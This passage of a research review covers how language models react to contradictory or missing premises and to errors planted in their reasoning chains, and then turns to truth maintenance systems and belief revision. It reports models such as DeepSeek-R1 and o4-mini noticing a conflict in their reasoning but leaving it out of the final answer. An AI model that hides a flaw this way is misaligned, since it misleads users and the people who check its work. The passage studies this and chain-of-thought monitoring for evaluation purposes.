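| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% | 414 | 669 | 494 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 35.3% | 70.1% | 1,529 | 3,629 | 1,776 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% | 219 | 304 | 444 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 24.7% | 70.0% | 255 | 347 | 522 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | 956 | 2,590 | 1,014 |
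| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% | 328 | 1,279 | 1,023 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 195 | 219 | 278 |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 331 | 782 | 664 |

The request raised every model's reporting rate by at least 26 percentage points. The most extreme case, o4-mini, almost never reported a flaw unasked but reported about three quarters of them when asked. It had also reported 99 per cent of the impossible maps, where the prompt told it to. An inability to find conflicts clearly doesn't explain why it reported so few flaws in the plain problems.

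The percentages understate how well models do on contradictory premises, because in half of the problems the flaw is in a worked solution instead. Models did best on direct contradictions, where DeepSeek-V3 reported more than 55 per cent without being asked to look for them. They did worse on indirect contradictions and worst when they had to finish a flawed solution. They also reported fewer flaws when the mathematics was harder. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from about 48 per cent on the grade-school problems to 29 per cent on the hardest, which was still the best result at that level.

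Li and colleagues found no consistent link between reasoning ability and critique. The Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison, because each can run with or without a chain of thought. The chain of thought raised the unasked rate by 6 to 11 points at all three sizes. So the low rates of DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and o4-mini probably come from something other than the chain of thought, such as how their developers trained them to answer.

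Some of the flaws are also questionable. In one problem, Sarah spends $300 on books at $15 each and shares them equally among four children. An inserted sentence says that both amounts are in euros. DeepSeek-V3 answered that each child gets 5 books, which is right in either currency. The example still counts as a failure because the response didn't mention the mismatch.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for later models. The 2026 forced-choice results from Islam and colleagues don't show whether they do, because they cover only small models.

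### Three answers to a question about yarn

DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning on a word problem that asks how many yards of yarn Mariah and her grandmother used altogether. In the problem, Mariah used a quarter of a skein and her grandmother used half a skein. A skein is 364 yards, and Mariah used 182 yards. A quarter of 364 is 91, not 182, so the premises conflict.

This comes up early in the chain of thought. The model considers whether the quarter is a red herring, whether the problem includes redundant information as a test, and then whether there is a misprint or a bad translation. It returns to the wording several times and tries reading "1/4" as a share of all the yarn. Eventually it states that the 182 yards contradict the fraction and decides that the problem "is intended to have us ignore the fraction".

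The final answer contains none of this. It gives Mariah's usage as 182 yards, "which is half of a skein", without mentioning the quarter, and adds the same amount for her grandmother to get a total of 364.

The conflict set here has three members, and giving up a different one leads to a different total:

| Premise given up | Total |
|---|---|
| Mariah used a quarter of a skein | 364 yards |
| Mariah used 182 yards | 273 yards |
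| A skein is 364 yards | 546 yards |

DeepSeek-R1 chose the first, which is a reasonable guess, but someone who reads only the answer cannot tell that it is a guess. Li and colleagues object to this because the model decides for the user and hides the flaw.

They found the same pattern in o4-mini. In one problem, a campus starts the year with 10 students and doubles its numbers every month until the end of May. Five doublings would add 310 students, but an inserted sentence uses only three. The reasoning includes the phrase "a slight mix-up", but the answer follows the inserted sentence and gives 70 additional students without comment.

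Two transcripts are too few to show how common this is. Li and colleagues also cite the high rates at which models find flaws when asked to look for them, but those models may not have looked without being asked.

The response lengths give another clue. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.7 times as much on flawed problems as on sound ones. Li and colleagues treat this as overthinking and as the cost of critiquing a flawed problem. But when the prompt asked for a check, its responses shrank almost to their normal length, even though it reported far more flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B with thinking show the same drop. For these models, detecting the flaw seems to be cheap, and most of the extra text probably comes from looking for a way to answer anyway. (This doesn't fit every model. With the request, o3-mini still wrote about three times its normal length.)

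### When a premise is missing

A question can also give too little information. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 grade-school problems and checked by hand that the altered problems had no solution. They define a missing-premise problem as one where the full set of premises entails exactly one answer but the reduced set doesn't.

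Missing premises and contradictory premises have opposite logical effects. If the library problem gave no percentage for German books, anywhere from 0 to 25 books could be Spanish, and the premises would not entail any particular number. With both percentages, no number is consistent with the premises, so in classical logic they entail every number.

The remedies differ too. When a premise is missing, more information can supply it, so the model should ask for the German share or answer that the number of Spanish books is 25 minus the number of German ones. Adding information doesn't resolve a contradiction, because no situation makes all the original premises true, and adding more premises can't change that. Someone has to withdraw or reinterpret a premise. Until then, the model can answer 20 if the German share is 10 per cent and 15 if it is 20 per cent.

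Despite this difference, reasoning models reacted to missing premises much as they had to contradictory ones:

| Model | Length, complete problem | Length, number missing | Declined to answer or asked for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

o1 is the exception here. It abstained more often than any of the non-reasoning models, though its responses still more than doubled in length. Fan and colleagues' most striking example is the question "What is the value of a?", with no other information. DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes and answered 2.

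Fan and colleagues, unlike Li and colleagues, counted how often a model expressed doubt in its reasoning but did not act on it. They split each chain of thought into steps and had GPT-4o judge whether each step expressed doubt that the question could be solved. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such doubt on 95.5 per cent of the problems with a missing number, on average by about the second step, but abstained on 16.5 per cent.

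A model that doubted every question would also get a high figure, and Fan and colleagues don't report the same measure for complete problems. But DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response when a number was missing and about 4 times when none was, so its doubt does seem to be a response to the missing number.

DeepSeek-R1 can abstain when the mismatch is obvious. When Fan and colleagues paired stories with the wrong questions, such as a story about cookies with a question about pencils, it abstained on 84 per cent of them. They suspect that its reluctance to abstain in other cases comes from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers without sufficiently limiting length. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, after which it wrote longer answers and abstained less often. This shows that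 fine-tuning can easily pass the habit from one model to another, but it doesn't explain how the habit began.

### Explaining the conflict away

People often respond to an apparent contradiction by finding a reading on which both statements are true. If Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, perhaps she buys it for her colleagues. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tested whether thirteen models, including three from the GPT-5.6 series, could do this when told to write one sentence that reconciles a pair of statements. It did not test how models react to a conflict unprompted.

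The pairs were only loosely contradictory. A hundred people had labelled each one, and "contradiction" was the most common label but never unanimous, with 62 per cent choosing it on average. An explanation can reconcile two statements only when at least one of them is open to interpretation, so no explanation could reconcile X2 with not-X2.

Another model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the explanations. A successful explanation had to be compatible with the first statement and, together with it, make the second statement probably true. The best model, GPT-5.6 sol, succeeded on about 62 per cent of pairs, with or without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, GPT-5.6 luna improved from 35 to 62 per cent, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, improved from 11 to 16 per cent.

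Longer reasoning was associated with less success. A response twice as long had 44 per cent lower odds of success, after adjusting for the model and for how many people had called the pair contradictory.

These success rates are probably too high. Two human annotators rated 104 explanations and agreed on 79. Among those 79, the humans had approved only 57 per cent of the explanations that the judge approved.

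An explanation is well supported when it relies on an ambiguity in the wording. In one pair, a man is first described as donating much of some material but not everything, and then as donating all of it. Chan and colleagues point out that "all of the material" could mean all that he had, even if the recipients needed more. This interpretation adds no events, and a reader can check it against the text.

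Other explanations add facts that aren't in the pairs. In one pair, a group of people cooked all their food in a single large clay pot but also used several pots. GPT-5.6 sol explained that they had replaced the pot several times as it wore out. In another pair, newspaper preprints cost a few cents but also as much as $5, and the same model proposed that the higher price was for a bundle of roughly 100. The models followed the prompt, and Chan and colleagues expect any real application to check such explanations before using them.

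The worn-out pot is useful as a hypothesis, because an archaeologist could look for fragments of the others. Stated as fact, it is an invention, and it may be more harmful than an open contradiction because the reader no longer sees anything to investigate. In a word problem there is usually nothing to investigate. A model could explain the library's two percentages by saying that somebody counted the German books in different years, but only whoever wrote the problem knows whether that is right, so the model should offer the explanation as a question.

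### Signs of a conflict inside the model

If neither the answer nor the chain of thought mentions a conflict, researchers can still look for signs of it in the model's internal activations. To study how models distinguish descriptions of reality from hypothetical and inconceivable ones, Lepori (2026) compared the activations that different kinds of sentence produce (Brown University, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, 2026). In open models such as GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, the activations differed between commonplace, improbable and impossible events.

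There is some evidence that Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, separates impossible statements from merely false ones. A probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) trained to tell true statements from false ones did not separate impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods. A second probe, trained to detect impossibility, separated them perfectly on topics that were not in its training data. Yet when the model had to label ordinary falsehoods, it called 12 out of 15 a "contradiction", so its labels often missed a distinction that was present in its activations.

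The evidence is limited because it comes from an exploratory test of one small model on at most about 160 short prompts. It is also correlational, and a probe can find information that a model never uses. The activations for impossible statements partly resembled those for nonsensical ones, so the second probe may be detecting oddness as well as impossibility.

Models' predictions also give reason for caution. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that under some conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. For example, models gave a higher probability to a brake issuing a parking ticket than to an explorer issuing one.

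These experiments concern single sentences, which is a bigger obstacle to applying their findings to word problems. Each sentence in the library problem is possible on its own, and only the combination is impossible. A model could recognise every impossible sentence and still miss the contradiction.

The LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* more directly addresses the gap between noticing and reporting. It presents evidence that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain. That would fit DeepSeek-R1's behaviour on the problems with missing numbers, although Llama 3.1 8B is a different and much smaller model.

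### Reading the trace as well as the answer

A checker that sees only DeepSeek-R1's final answer about the yarn will find correct arithmetic, since half of 364 is 182, and 182 plus 182 is 364. To find the problem, it must either compare the answer with the original premises, one of which the answer omits, or read the chain of thought, where the contradiction appears explicitly. An answer can consist of valid steps from only some of the premises, so besides checking that each step follows, the checker must check which premises the reasoning dropped and whether the answer discloses the omission.

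The chain of thought is not a complete record either. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction. A model could also resolve a conflict between premises without mentioning it. A checker would then find no sign of the conflict in the trace and would have to test the premises for consistency itself.

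## Models that contradict their own earlier steps

In the library and yarn problems, the contradiction was part of the question. A model's response to its own false line is hard to study in ordinary output, because someone has to find the first false line in every chain. Researchers therefore take a chain of thought, falsify one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue as if it had written the false step itself.

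### Three ways to continue from a false step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, illustrate the method with a short sum. Someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the model's original step correctly gives a total of 8. In the altered step she buys 7 more, for a total of 12. The model can continue in three ways:

| Outcome | What the model writes next | Answer | What the text now contains |
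|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | The problem says 3, not 7, so the total is 8 | right | 12, openly withdrawn |
| Silent bypass | She has 8 apples | right | both 12 and 8 |
| Propagation | She now has 12 apples | wrong | only 12, which conflicts with the question |

Only explicit correction removes the mistaken line. Silent bypass produces the right answer but leaves a contradiction in the text. Propagation leaves a consistent chain, since 5 plus 7 is 12 and the later steps follow from it, so a checker has to compare the altered step with the question to find the error.

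A model can also propagate an error by dropping a true premise. In one of Jia and Mu's logic puzzles, A is to the left of B and B is to the left of C, but the altered step concludes that A is to the right of C. The three statements form a conflict set. The model continued with the order C, A, B, which fits the altered conclusion and the first premise but contradicts the second. In effect, it repaired the conflict by dropping a premise to keep a conclusion that was supposed to follow from it.

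### How often the error spreads

Jia and Mu ran the experiment on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in several steps, and altered a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They sorted the continuations with a keyword rule and then with Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

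| Model | Questions | Accuracy with no planted error | Silent bypass | Explicit correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
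| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagate more often on questions that are harder for the model. The same pattern appears within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. Gemma propagated 7.5 per cent of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent in global facts. Jia and Mu regard this comparison as their cleanest evidence.

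The three sets of questions are harder to compare, because the GSM8K errors were altered numbers or operators while the others were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried the missing combinations on Gemma. False statements that gave a wrong number spread in 6.5 per cent of GSM8K continuations, hardly more than altered numbers did. On a set of multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, altered numbers spread in 64.5 per cent of continuations. The size of the error made little difference, and adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as doubling it.

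In a regression on all the Gemma results, difficulty accounts for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8 per cent. These figures exclude unexplained variation, and the type of error still mattered a great deal within multistep arithmetic, where false statements spread in only 18.6 per cent of continuations. Jia and Mu also ranked multistep arithmetic as the hardest of four difficulty levels, although false statements spread less there than on MMLU.

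The type of false statement also mattered on MMLU. Confident assertions of a wrong answer propagated 31 per cent of the time, while negations of a fact propagated only 8.5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, however, negation was among the errors that spread most, so negations don't seem to be easier to catch in general.

The split between bypass and correction is much less reliable than the propagation rate. Jia and Mu tried four differently worded judge prompts on the 15,336 Gemma continuations that had not propagated the error, and the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4 to 89 per cent. The original prompt instructed the judge to count a model as correcting the error if it used the right number without comment. Two people who labelled 500 continuations usually called that a bypass, and the judge's labels matched theirs best under the wording that gave 89 per cent. So most recoveries probably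 happened without comment, including many that the table lists as corrections.

The same two people found that the propagation rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. On a random sample, they put it at 24 per cent, compared with 44 per cent using the study's labels. The difference arose because the scoring had marked some right answers as wrong. Their rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15 per cent and zero, so the three benchmarks stay in the same order, but with smaller gaps between them.

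Jia and Mu altered the steps that DeepSeek writes after its chain of thought, so the model may still have had an intact solution to copy from. This could explain its low propagation rates, which Jia and Mu attribute to training that made the model check its own work.

### Larger models and more damaging errors

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. "Single-utterance" means the model gets no second turn to review its work. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then planted an error, for example by changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model finished the solution. In another condition, all the models continued from solutions that a different model had begun.

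| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error in its own text | GSM8K, error in another model's text | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error in its own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
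| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

A single planted error lowered the GSM8K scores of the three smallest models by about 78 points, and DeepSeek-R1's by 7. Only QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, but the others sometimes corrected themselves openly too. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. After a planted sentence that used 1.5, Llama 3.3 70B pointed out that this didn't match the problem and recalculated her overtime rate as $12. The table counts only right answers, so it doesn't separate such corrections from cases where a model worked around the error without mentioning it.

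QwQ recovered from errors far less often in another model's text than in its own. Silver and colleagues concluded from its solutions that QwQ starts checking itself only when the preceding text is in its usual style. This is a problem for planted-error experiments in general, since the planted sentence always comes from outside the model. They also warn that an error from outside may be unusually easy to spot, which would inflate the recovery rates.

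The two studies found very different recovery rates on GSM8K. Gemma 2 27B solved 12 per cent of the problems after an error was planted in its own text, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B solved 96 per cent in Jia and Mu's experiment. Jia and Mu left out questions that the model could not solve, but that explains little of the gap, because Gemma 2 27B solves 91 per cent of GSM8K problems without a planted error. The kind of error is a more likely reason. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the errors for Gemma 2 27B and could tailor each one to the solution, whereas Jia and Mu's GSM8K errors changed a number or an operator. A recovery rate therefore depends on how the errors are planted as well as on the model.

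The findings also conflict on how problem difficulty affects recovery from errors. MATH-500 consists of competition problems and is harder than GSM8K, but all seven models kept a larger share of their normal accuracy on it after an error. For Gemma 2 27B, the share was 44 per cent on MATH-500 and 13 per cent on GSM8K. Perhaps a 100-token opening takes up less of a long solution and leaves more room to recover. But Jia and Mu found that errors spread more when more steps remained, which makes this explanation doubtful. The link they found between difficulty and error propagation may not hold for other tasks or other ways of planting errors.

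### Right answers after wrong chains

A reasoning model has a second chance to recover from an error when it writes its answer after the chain of thought. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the chain and the answer separately. They had GPT-5 write one false calculation for each question, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and inserted it into the chains of four open models. In one case, the error led the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to conclude in its chain that the answer was $20, but it then gave the user the correct answer, $18.

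This was the usual outcome for the three DeepSeek-R1 models in the study. They gave a right answer after a wrong chain on 55 to 78 per cent of the GSM8K problems and openly corrected the error on fewer than 6 per cent. By contrast, Qwen3 4B recovered within the chain on 43 per cent of the GSM8K problems and 82 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, and silently on another 20 and 11 per cent, respectively.

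Phan and colleagues infer that the models have a hidden ability to detect errors, and they tested two simpler explanations. The models might have memorised the answers to public benchmarks, but they also recovered on new, unpublished problems. They might have ignored the chain and solved the question afresh, but some still recovered when the question was hidden. Even in that second test, a model could recover without detecting the error, because a line such as "3 + 4 = 6" still contains the right numbers and the model could simply redo the sum. If the planted line said that someone bought 7 apples instead of 3, hiding the question would remove the only source of the correct number.

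To find the ability inside the models, Phan and colleagues took the average activations during the final answer in runs where the model had silently recovered from a planted error, and subtracted the average from runs with no planted error. They call the resulting direction in the model's activations the critique vector. In Qwen3 4B, the words most closely associated with it include "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually".

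Adding the vector to the activations while a model was generating text made it better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made it worse. Adding it also improved final answers when the models had extra time to think. These interventions are better evidence than the fact that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of run almost perfectly, since it might just have picked up that one context contained bad arithmetic. (Phan and colleagues did check that recovered and unrecovered runs also differ from each other.)

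Jia and Mu had much less success with a similar intervention on Gemma 2 9B. A classifier predicted from the activations whether the model would bypass an error with 79 per cent accuracy, 12 percentage points better than always guessing the most common outcome. But pushing the activations along a single direction did not change what the model did. Using eight directions at the strongest setting changed 14 of the 57 cases in which the model had propagated the error. The two results are compatible, because a model can get better at spotting errors on average even if researchers can't switch a particular continuation from one outcome to another.

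Silent recovery, where a right answer follows a wrong chain, almost disappears when nobody plants an error. It happened at most 1.9 per cent of the time on untouched problems. Among the wrong chains alone, the rate was about 11 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on GSM8K and less than 10 per cent in every other case. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models do not use their critique ability on ordinary chains.

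A simpler reading is that the two groups contain different problems. Planted errors mostly occur in problems that the model can solve, while chains that go wrong without one usually involve problems that are hard for the model, so it has no right answer to return to. The figures also miss any mistake that a model made and fixed within its chain, because they classify each chain by its conclusion. Still, the high recovery rates for planted errors clearly do not carry over to a model's own mistakes.

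### Contradictions that nobody planted

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studied a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics competition problems. Gemini 3 Pro marked the invalid steps, and people checked the marks. Errors often began early and spread through steps that made sense locally, much as in the example with the altered number of apples. Sometimes the model could still reach the right answer from the same point in the chain.

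Research on self-contradiction began with much easier questions. In *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) asked models whom a pronoun refers to. They counted the reasoning as self-contradictory if it was sound but the answer was wrong, if it was faulty but the answer was right, or if its steps contradicted each other. In one example, a cleaner got mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". The model first wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, then concluded that "she" was the cleaner.

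Liu and colleagues gave models 50 questions from a test of gender bias, with no worked examples in the prompt, and found self-contradictory reasoning in 28 per cent of GPT-3.5's responses, 48 per cent of Mistral 7B's and 10 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's. These rates include right answers supported by bad reasons, which need not contradict anything. The models gave their answers before their reasons, so the reasons could not have produced the answers, but Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern when the reasons came first. GPT-4 was poor at detecting self-contradictory reasoning, scoring 52.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 66.7 for people.

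*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter definition to newer models. Eight models have to find the best explanation for some evidence, such as the culprit in a detective story. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, splits each chain into steps and flags a step as an unresolved contradiction if a later step contradicts it and the chain never acknowledges the conflict. If the chain acknowledges the error and changes direction, the judge counts it as backtracking. GPT-5.6 Luna backtracked in only 1 of 684 chains.

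Unresolved contradictions were more common in chains that ended in a wrong answer, starting from the first steps. Salimi and colleagues call this the earliest sign of an eventual error. Because they scaled each measure separately, the comparison shows where in the chain the difference lies but not how large it is. The judge also flags the earlier of two conflicting steps, which it can do only after reading the later one, so someone following the chain as the model wrote it would have seen nothing wrong at the first step.

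In one murder mystery, the judge flagged three of the four steps in GPT-5.6 Luna's chain. The model correctly labeled Justin Tanner "a likely suspect" but then gave Ed Puckett as its answer, who had left the fitting room before the victim was last seen alive.

The judge's verdicts should be treated with caution because Salimi and colleagues reviewed random samples but did not systematically measure the judge's accuracy. Their own examples also raise doubts about it. They illustrate a contradiction present from the first step with a chain that accuses a boy called Rusty of stealing a book. The accusation is unsupported, but no two sentences in the chain clearly contradict each other.

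Another story introduces a suspect, Homer, as a janitor and later calls him the victim's financial adviser. Gemini 3.8 Flash noticed this and tried to reconcile the two descriptions. The judge marked that step as harmful, perhaps because the model was also building a case against Homer, who was innocent. Salimi and colleagues describe the model as confused, but the contradiction is in the story itself. The judge also marked the last step as harmful, although the model observed there that nothing placed Homer at the scene, which is a good reason to choose the only other suspect.

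### What the written steps can establish

The model that silently corrected its hypotenuse did on its own what Jia and Mu provoked with the apples. In both cases the written error did not determine the answer, so checking the text does not check the computation that produced the answer. A checker may object to a false line that the model never used, or approve a flawless chain that did not produce the answer. Jia and Mu cite earlier work in which reasoning models influenced by a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time.

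Jia and Mu conclude that reading a model's chain is uninformative on easy tasks, because the chain has little influence on the answer. On hard tasks the model follows the chain, errors included, so a monitor has to intervene before the model commits to an answer. The timing matters less when the answer isn't needed immediately, since a checker who reads the finished chain before anybody relies on the answer may still catch a propagated error.

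The first half of the conclusion also claims more than the experiment shows. A model that ignores a false step from someone else may still depend on the true steps it wrote itself. The question and the earlier steps remain available, so it may have used those instead. Jia and Mu acknowledge that chains may faithfully reflect the model's computation even when bypassing is frequent, since their experiment tests only whether the text constrains the answer.

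How much silent bypass matters depends on what the checker is for. Finding out why a model gave an answer, for example whether it has a hidden motive, requires the text to match the computation. Checking whether the answer is right doesn't require that match, because a valid derivation from true premises supports its conclusion even if the model didn't use it. If the question says that she had 5 apples and bought 3, then 5 + 3 = 8 supports the answer 8 however the model arrived at it.

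Silent bypass, in which a model moves past a wrong step without correcting it, makes a chain of thought harder to check because the wrong line stays in the text. Suppose the text gives a total as 12 and later as 8. A checker that treats every earlier line as a premise can derive any conclusion from that contradiction. An explicit correction identifies the line to discard, as does a solver that sends the model back to a failed step. After a silent bypass, the checker has to work out that the 12 is wrong and which later steps, if any, relied on it.

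## Withdrawing what depends on a conflict: truth maintenance

Once a checker finds that a line is wrong, it can identify the later steps that relied on that line from a record of what each step depends on. AI researchers automated this in the 1970s with truth maintenance systems. Most later systems derive from the one described in *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979).

A truth maintenance system stores the inferences reported by a separate program, the problem solver, which does the reasoning. It labels each statement "in" if it is currently believed and "out" if it is not. Each conclusion also has a justification, which lists the statements used to infer it. In the design set out in Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, each statement's entry also lists the justifications that the statement contributes to, so the system can follow the links in both directions.

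Some statements are assumptions, which hold unless there is evidence against them. When the problem solver reports a contradiction, the system follows the justifications back from the conflicting statements to the assumptions they depend on. It then withdraws one of those assumptions by recording a reason against it. The system also withdraws any conclusions that have no other justification, and leaves everything else as it was. Researchers call this dependency-directed backtracking. Doyle (1977) explained in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* that it works because the justifications identify the assumptions behind any particular belief.

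### The example in Doyle's system

In the example from the first section, a chain of five rules, R1 to R5, leads from X0 to X5, another premise denies X2, and a separate rule, R6, leads from Y0 to Y1. All nine premises are treated as assumptions. The problem solver derives X1 from X0 and R1, X2 from X1 and R2, and so on up to X5. It also derives Y1 from Y0 and R6.

X2 now conflicts with not-X2. The justification for X2 leads back to X1 and R2, and the one for X1 leads back to X0 and R1. Not-X2 is itself an assumption. The trace therefore ends at X0, R1, R2 and not-X2, which are exactly the members of the conflict set. Withdrawing any of them removes the contradiction:

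| Assumption withdrawn | X1 | X2 to X5 | Not-X2 | Y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | out | out | in | in |
| R1 | out | out | in | in |
| R2 | in | out | in | in |
| Not-X2 | in | in | out | in |

Y1 survives every time because it rests only on Y0 and R6, and the trace reaches neither.

"Out" means unsupported, not false. If the system withdraws X0, X1 goes out, but "not-X1" does not come in unless the problem solver separately infers it from not-X2 and R2. The system keeps the justifications of everything that goes out, so if X0 returns, X1 to X5 can return with it without the problem solver deriving them again.

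A conclusion stays in if it has a second justification. If the premises also included "if Y1 then X5", for example, X5 would stay in after X0 was withdrawn, because Y1 could justify it instead.

This process starts only when the problem solver finds the contradiction. If it never derives X2, the system has nothing to trace, and X0 and not-X2 both stay in. The small models that answered "True" in the Logic Chain test may have failed to find the contradiction, in which case truth maintenance could not have helped them.

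### De Kleer's labels

Doyle's system keeps one set of beliefs at a time, which must be consistent. To compare what follows without X0 with what follows without R2, it has to switch from one set to the other and relabel the statements. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, found this too slow for his work on electronic circuits, where he needed to compare contradictory possibilities side by side.

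His system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. When assumptions lead to a contradiction, the system records them as a "nogood", a set that nobody may assume all together, and deletes any set in a label that contains a nogood. Suppose that a careless problem solver has also used X2 and not-X2 to derive Q, the statement that the moon is made of cheese:

| Statement | Label before the nogood | Label after the nogood |
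|---|---|---|
| X2 | {X0, R1, R2} | unchanged |
| X5 | {X0, R1, R2, R3, R4, R5} | unchanged |
| Not-X2 | {not-X2} | unchanged |
| X5 and not-X2 | {X0, R1, R2, R3, R4, R5, not-X2} | empty |
| Q | {X0, R1, R2, not-X2} | empty |
| Y1 | {Y0, R6} | unchanged |

The nogood is {X0, R1, R2, not-X2}. It doesn't change the label of X5, because the assumptions behind X5 are consistent on their own. X5 still holds, but only under X0 and all five rules. Only statements that need both sides of the conflict lose their support. Y1 depends only on Y0 and R6, so the conflict doesn't affect it.

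The labels also stop Turing's detour, which reaches Q without asserting X2. That derivation combines not-X2 with R1, R2 and X0, so Q gets the same label as in the table, and the system deletes it once the problem solver finds the contradiction.

De Kleer's reply to the principle of explosion was that few problem solvers would actually go on to deduce everything, and that conclusions from unaffected data remain useful. Earlier systems insisted on consistency, he argued, because finding out which data a contradiction affects was expensive. With assumption sets in the labels, it takes a simple subset test. (The labels themselves can become very large, because a statement may follow from many different combinations of assumptions.)

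Storing nogoods also saves work. In one of de Kleer's examples, three variables x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. Each value requires a very long calculation, and y must give a different result from both x and z. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which always revises the most recent choice, takes 14, and de Kleer counts eight of those as easy to avoid. For instance, ordinary backtracking finds that y = 0 clashes with z = 0 when x is 0, then finds the same clash again when x is 1. A system that has stored the clash as a nogood skips the second attempt.

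### Choosing what to give up

Both systems reduce nine suspects to four but give no reason to prefer any one of them. Doyle stressed that problem solvers have to choose between alternative systems of beliefs. He outlined a mechanism that could apply rules to guide the choice, but the mechanism does not supply the rules.

More evidence can sometimes settle which assumption to withdraw. De Kleer's earlier program for troubleshooting circuits assumed that each component worked and predicted measurements from those assumptions. A wrong prediction meant that at least one component in a known set was faulty. The best next measurement was the one that revealed most about the assumptions still in doubt. In the example, a reasoner could look for independent evidence about X1. It must then withdraw R2 or not-X2 if X1 is true, and X0 or R1 if X1 is false.

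Without new evidence, a reasoner needs a policy, and belief revision theory tries to describe a rational one. Its standard version, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes its three operations: expansion adds a belief, contraction removes beliefs, and revision adds a belief while removing old ones that conflict with it. The guiding principle is minimal change, so a reasoner shouldn't give up more than the conflict requires.

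Minimal change rules out dropping both X0 and R1, since dropping either one restores consistency. It does not determine which one of the four beliefs to drop. AGM uses a preference ordering over beliefs, often called epistemic entrenchment, to make that choice, and the reasoner gives up the least entrenched belief. If X0 is a careful observation, the rules are well established and not-X2 is a rumour, the reasoner gives up not-X2.

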